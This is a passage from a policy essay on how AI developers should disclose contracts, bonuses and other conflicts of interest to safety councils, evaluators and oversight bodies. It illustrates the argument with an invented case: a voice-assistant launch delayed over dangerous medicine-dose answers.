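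A public statement of which relevant contracts a council saw is a modest safeguard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The statement lets outsiders give less weight to advice from a council that saw no contracts, but even if the council saw all of them, outsiders still can't check whether it was right about the model.

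### How the duty would vary with power

A committee that can stop a release should be told more about conflicts than a council whose advice the company can ignore, because the committee's mistakes take effect directly. The duty might vary as follows.

| Body | What the developer discloses | What the body can do about an omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert council | A one-page summary for each listed question, and written answers to follow-up questions | Revise its advice and report publicly that it lacked information |
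| Outside evaluator | Any deadline or contract that limits what she can test or for how long | Describe the limit alongside her results |
| Committee that can halt a release | The summary, and the contracts themselves on request | Treat the request for approval as incomplete |
| Trust that elects directors | A yearly account of major exposures and executives' stakes, and notice of large new commitments | Question the directors and, in a serious case, replace them |

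The trust gets less information about each launch because it doesn't decide on launches. Its members need to know whether the company's commitments are making the directors less willing to slow down, which is easier to see over a year than in the week before a release.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a company plans to launch a voice assistant on March 1. In 2,000 long test conversations, the assistant recommended a dangerous dose of medicine nine times. The company asks its council of eight experts whether to delay the launch by six weeks to fix the fault and test again. Under their terms of appointment, the experts are to judge safety and leave the company's finances to its managers.

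On February 8, the head of product briefs the council and gives it a list of every planned test. He suggests a two-week delay as a compromise. The members record their first judgments that evening. The next day they receive this page:

> The question is whether to delay the launch of the voice assistant by six weeks, from March 1 to April 12. We owe a customer $2 million for each week of delay after March 15, so a two-week delay would cost nothing and a six-week delay would cost $8 million. If we launch after May 10, the customer can cancel a contract worth $50 million to $80 million a year. The head of product, who briefed you yesterday and chose which tests to run, will lose a bonus worth about a third of his annual pay if we launch after March 31. A family is suing us over a dangerous dose recommended by an earlier product, and we attach the public complaint. We asked the sales, finance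 and human resources departments about contracts, pay and investments that depend on the launch date. We know of no other material exposure, and will tell you within two working days if that changes. The general counsel, whose bonus does not depend on the launch date, signed this disclosure.

The page doesn't name the customer or estimate the family's chances of winning, so it would be of little help to a competitor or the family's lawyers. It doesn't mention that the lawsuit, like the Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI, gives the company reasons both to fix the fault and to avoid a written finding about it, and few lawyers would say so in a letter.

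The council may learn more from the grace period than from the $8 million, which a company of Anthropic's size would hardly notice, though a smaller one might. The head of product's compromise exactly matches the longest delay that costs nothing. This could be a coincidence, so the members ask the engineers, who say the repair and new tests would take at least five weeks.

Because of the bonus, the members also ask to read the transcripts of six conversations that staff had left out of the results because they considered them unclear. In four of the six, the assistant recommended a dangerous dose to someone who hadn't asked an obviously medical question. The council records its final judgment on February 15.

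| | February 8, before the disclosure | February 15, after the disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay by six weeks | 5 members | 6 members |
| Launch on March 1 and block medical questions | 3 members | 2 members |
| Main evidence | Nine dangerous answers in 2,000 conversations | Four more dangerous answers, which the block would have missed |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Yes, according to 6 members | No, according to all 8, until staff retest the block |

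Two members switched from launching to delaying because the transcripts showed that the block wouldn't work. A third switched from delaying to launching and wrote that $8 million was too much to spend on such a rare fault. The company may agree with her, but its managers can weigh that cost without a safety council. Because she had to explain the change, they can see that she had no new safety evidence for launching the assistant.

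The last row of the table separates the council's recommendation from its view of the evidence. METR drew the same distinction in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Without this distinction, managers could quote the two members who wanted to launch as if they had been satisfied with the tests.

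The example is tidier than a real case would be, because the council asked for the right transcripts and staff had kept them. The council might instead have spent the week on the contract and learned nothing about the assistant. Someone suspicious enough might also have asked for the six missing conversations without knowing about the bonus.

### Can a company bury its advisers in paper?

A company could comply with the duty but defeat its purpose by disclosing everything. Suppose it sends a council 400 contracts of 30 pages each. At two minutes a page, a member would need 400 hours to read them, which would take six years and eight months if she gave the council five hours a month.

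Even full-time evaluators have this problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's six-person team that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". He thought the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. If the team also had to read sales contracts, it could get worse at testing models.

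A one-page limit on the summary would help, as would a rule that facts appearing only in an attachment don't count as disclosed. Under that rule, a company that put the cancellation date only on page 311 of an appendix would have failed to disclose it. This gives the general counsel a reason to put the important terms in the summary. The page limit also gives her a lot of discretion over what to include, so somebody outside the launch team should compare a few summaries with the contracts each year. A lawyer working a few days a year for the council could do this, paid by the company through a fund that managers can't cut.

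The one-page summary could leave out something important when a decision affects dozens of contracts, as a pause in a large training run might. In that case, it could group similar contracts and give a total for each month of delay. An adviser would lose some detail but would be much more likely to read the summary.

### What does a body gain if the company can ignore it?

In the invented example, the company could tell the council about the bonus and the penalty, then disregard its advice and release the faulty assistant to users on March 1. Axon's ethics board was in much the same position when the company announced its Taser drone, and seeing a revenue forecast would hardly have helped the board.

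A council that knows about an exposure can give better advice to the people with power, even though it gains none itself. By asking questions, the council uncovered four dangerous answers that a board committee might never have heard about. For the committee to benefit, it has to get the council's judgments directly, along with the disclosure. If the head of product summarises them, he could report that opinion was divided and leave out the transcripts.

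The company could also promise to answer the council in writing before the launch. Managers could still reject the advice, but they would have to say whether they disagreed about the danger or thought a delay too expensive. They might give a safety reason when the real one was money. A council that had seen the contract would be better able to notice this, particularly if managers now insisted that two weeks was long enough.

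Disclosure is probably not worth much if no committee sees the advice, managers don't have to reply, and members can't publish anything. A council in that position should first ask for the full list of tests and the right to disagree publicly. If it can get only one, the list would probably improve its advice more, but the right to disagree publicly would make that advice harder to ignore.
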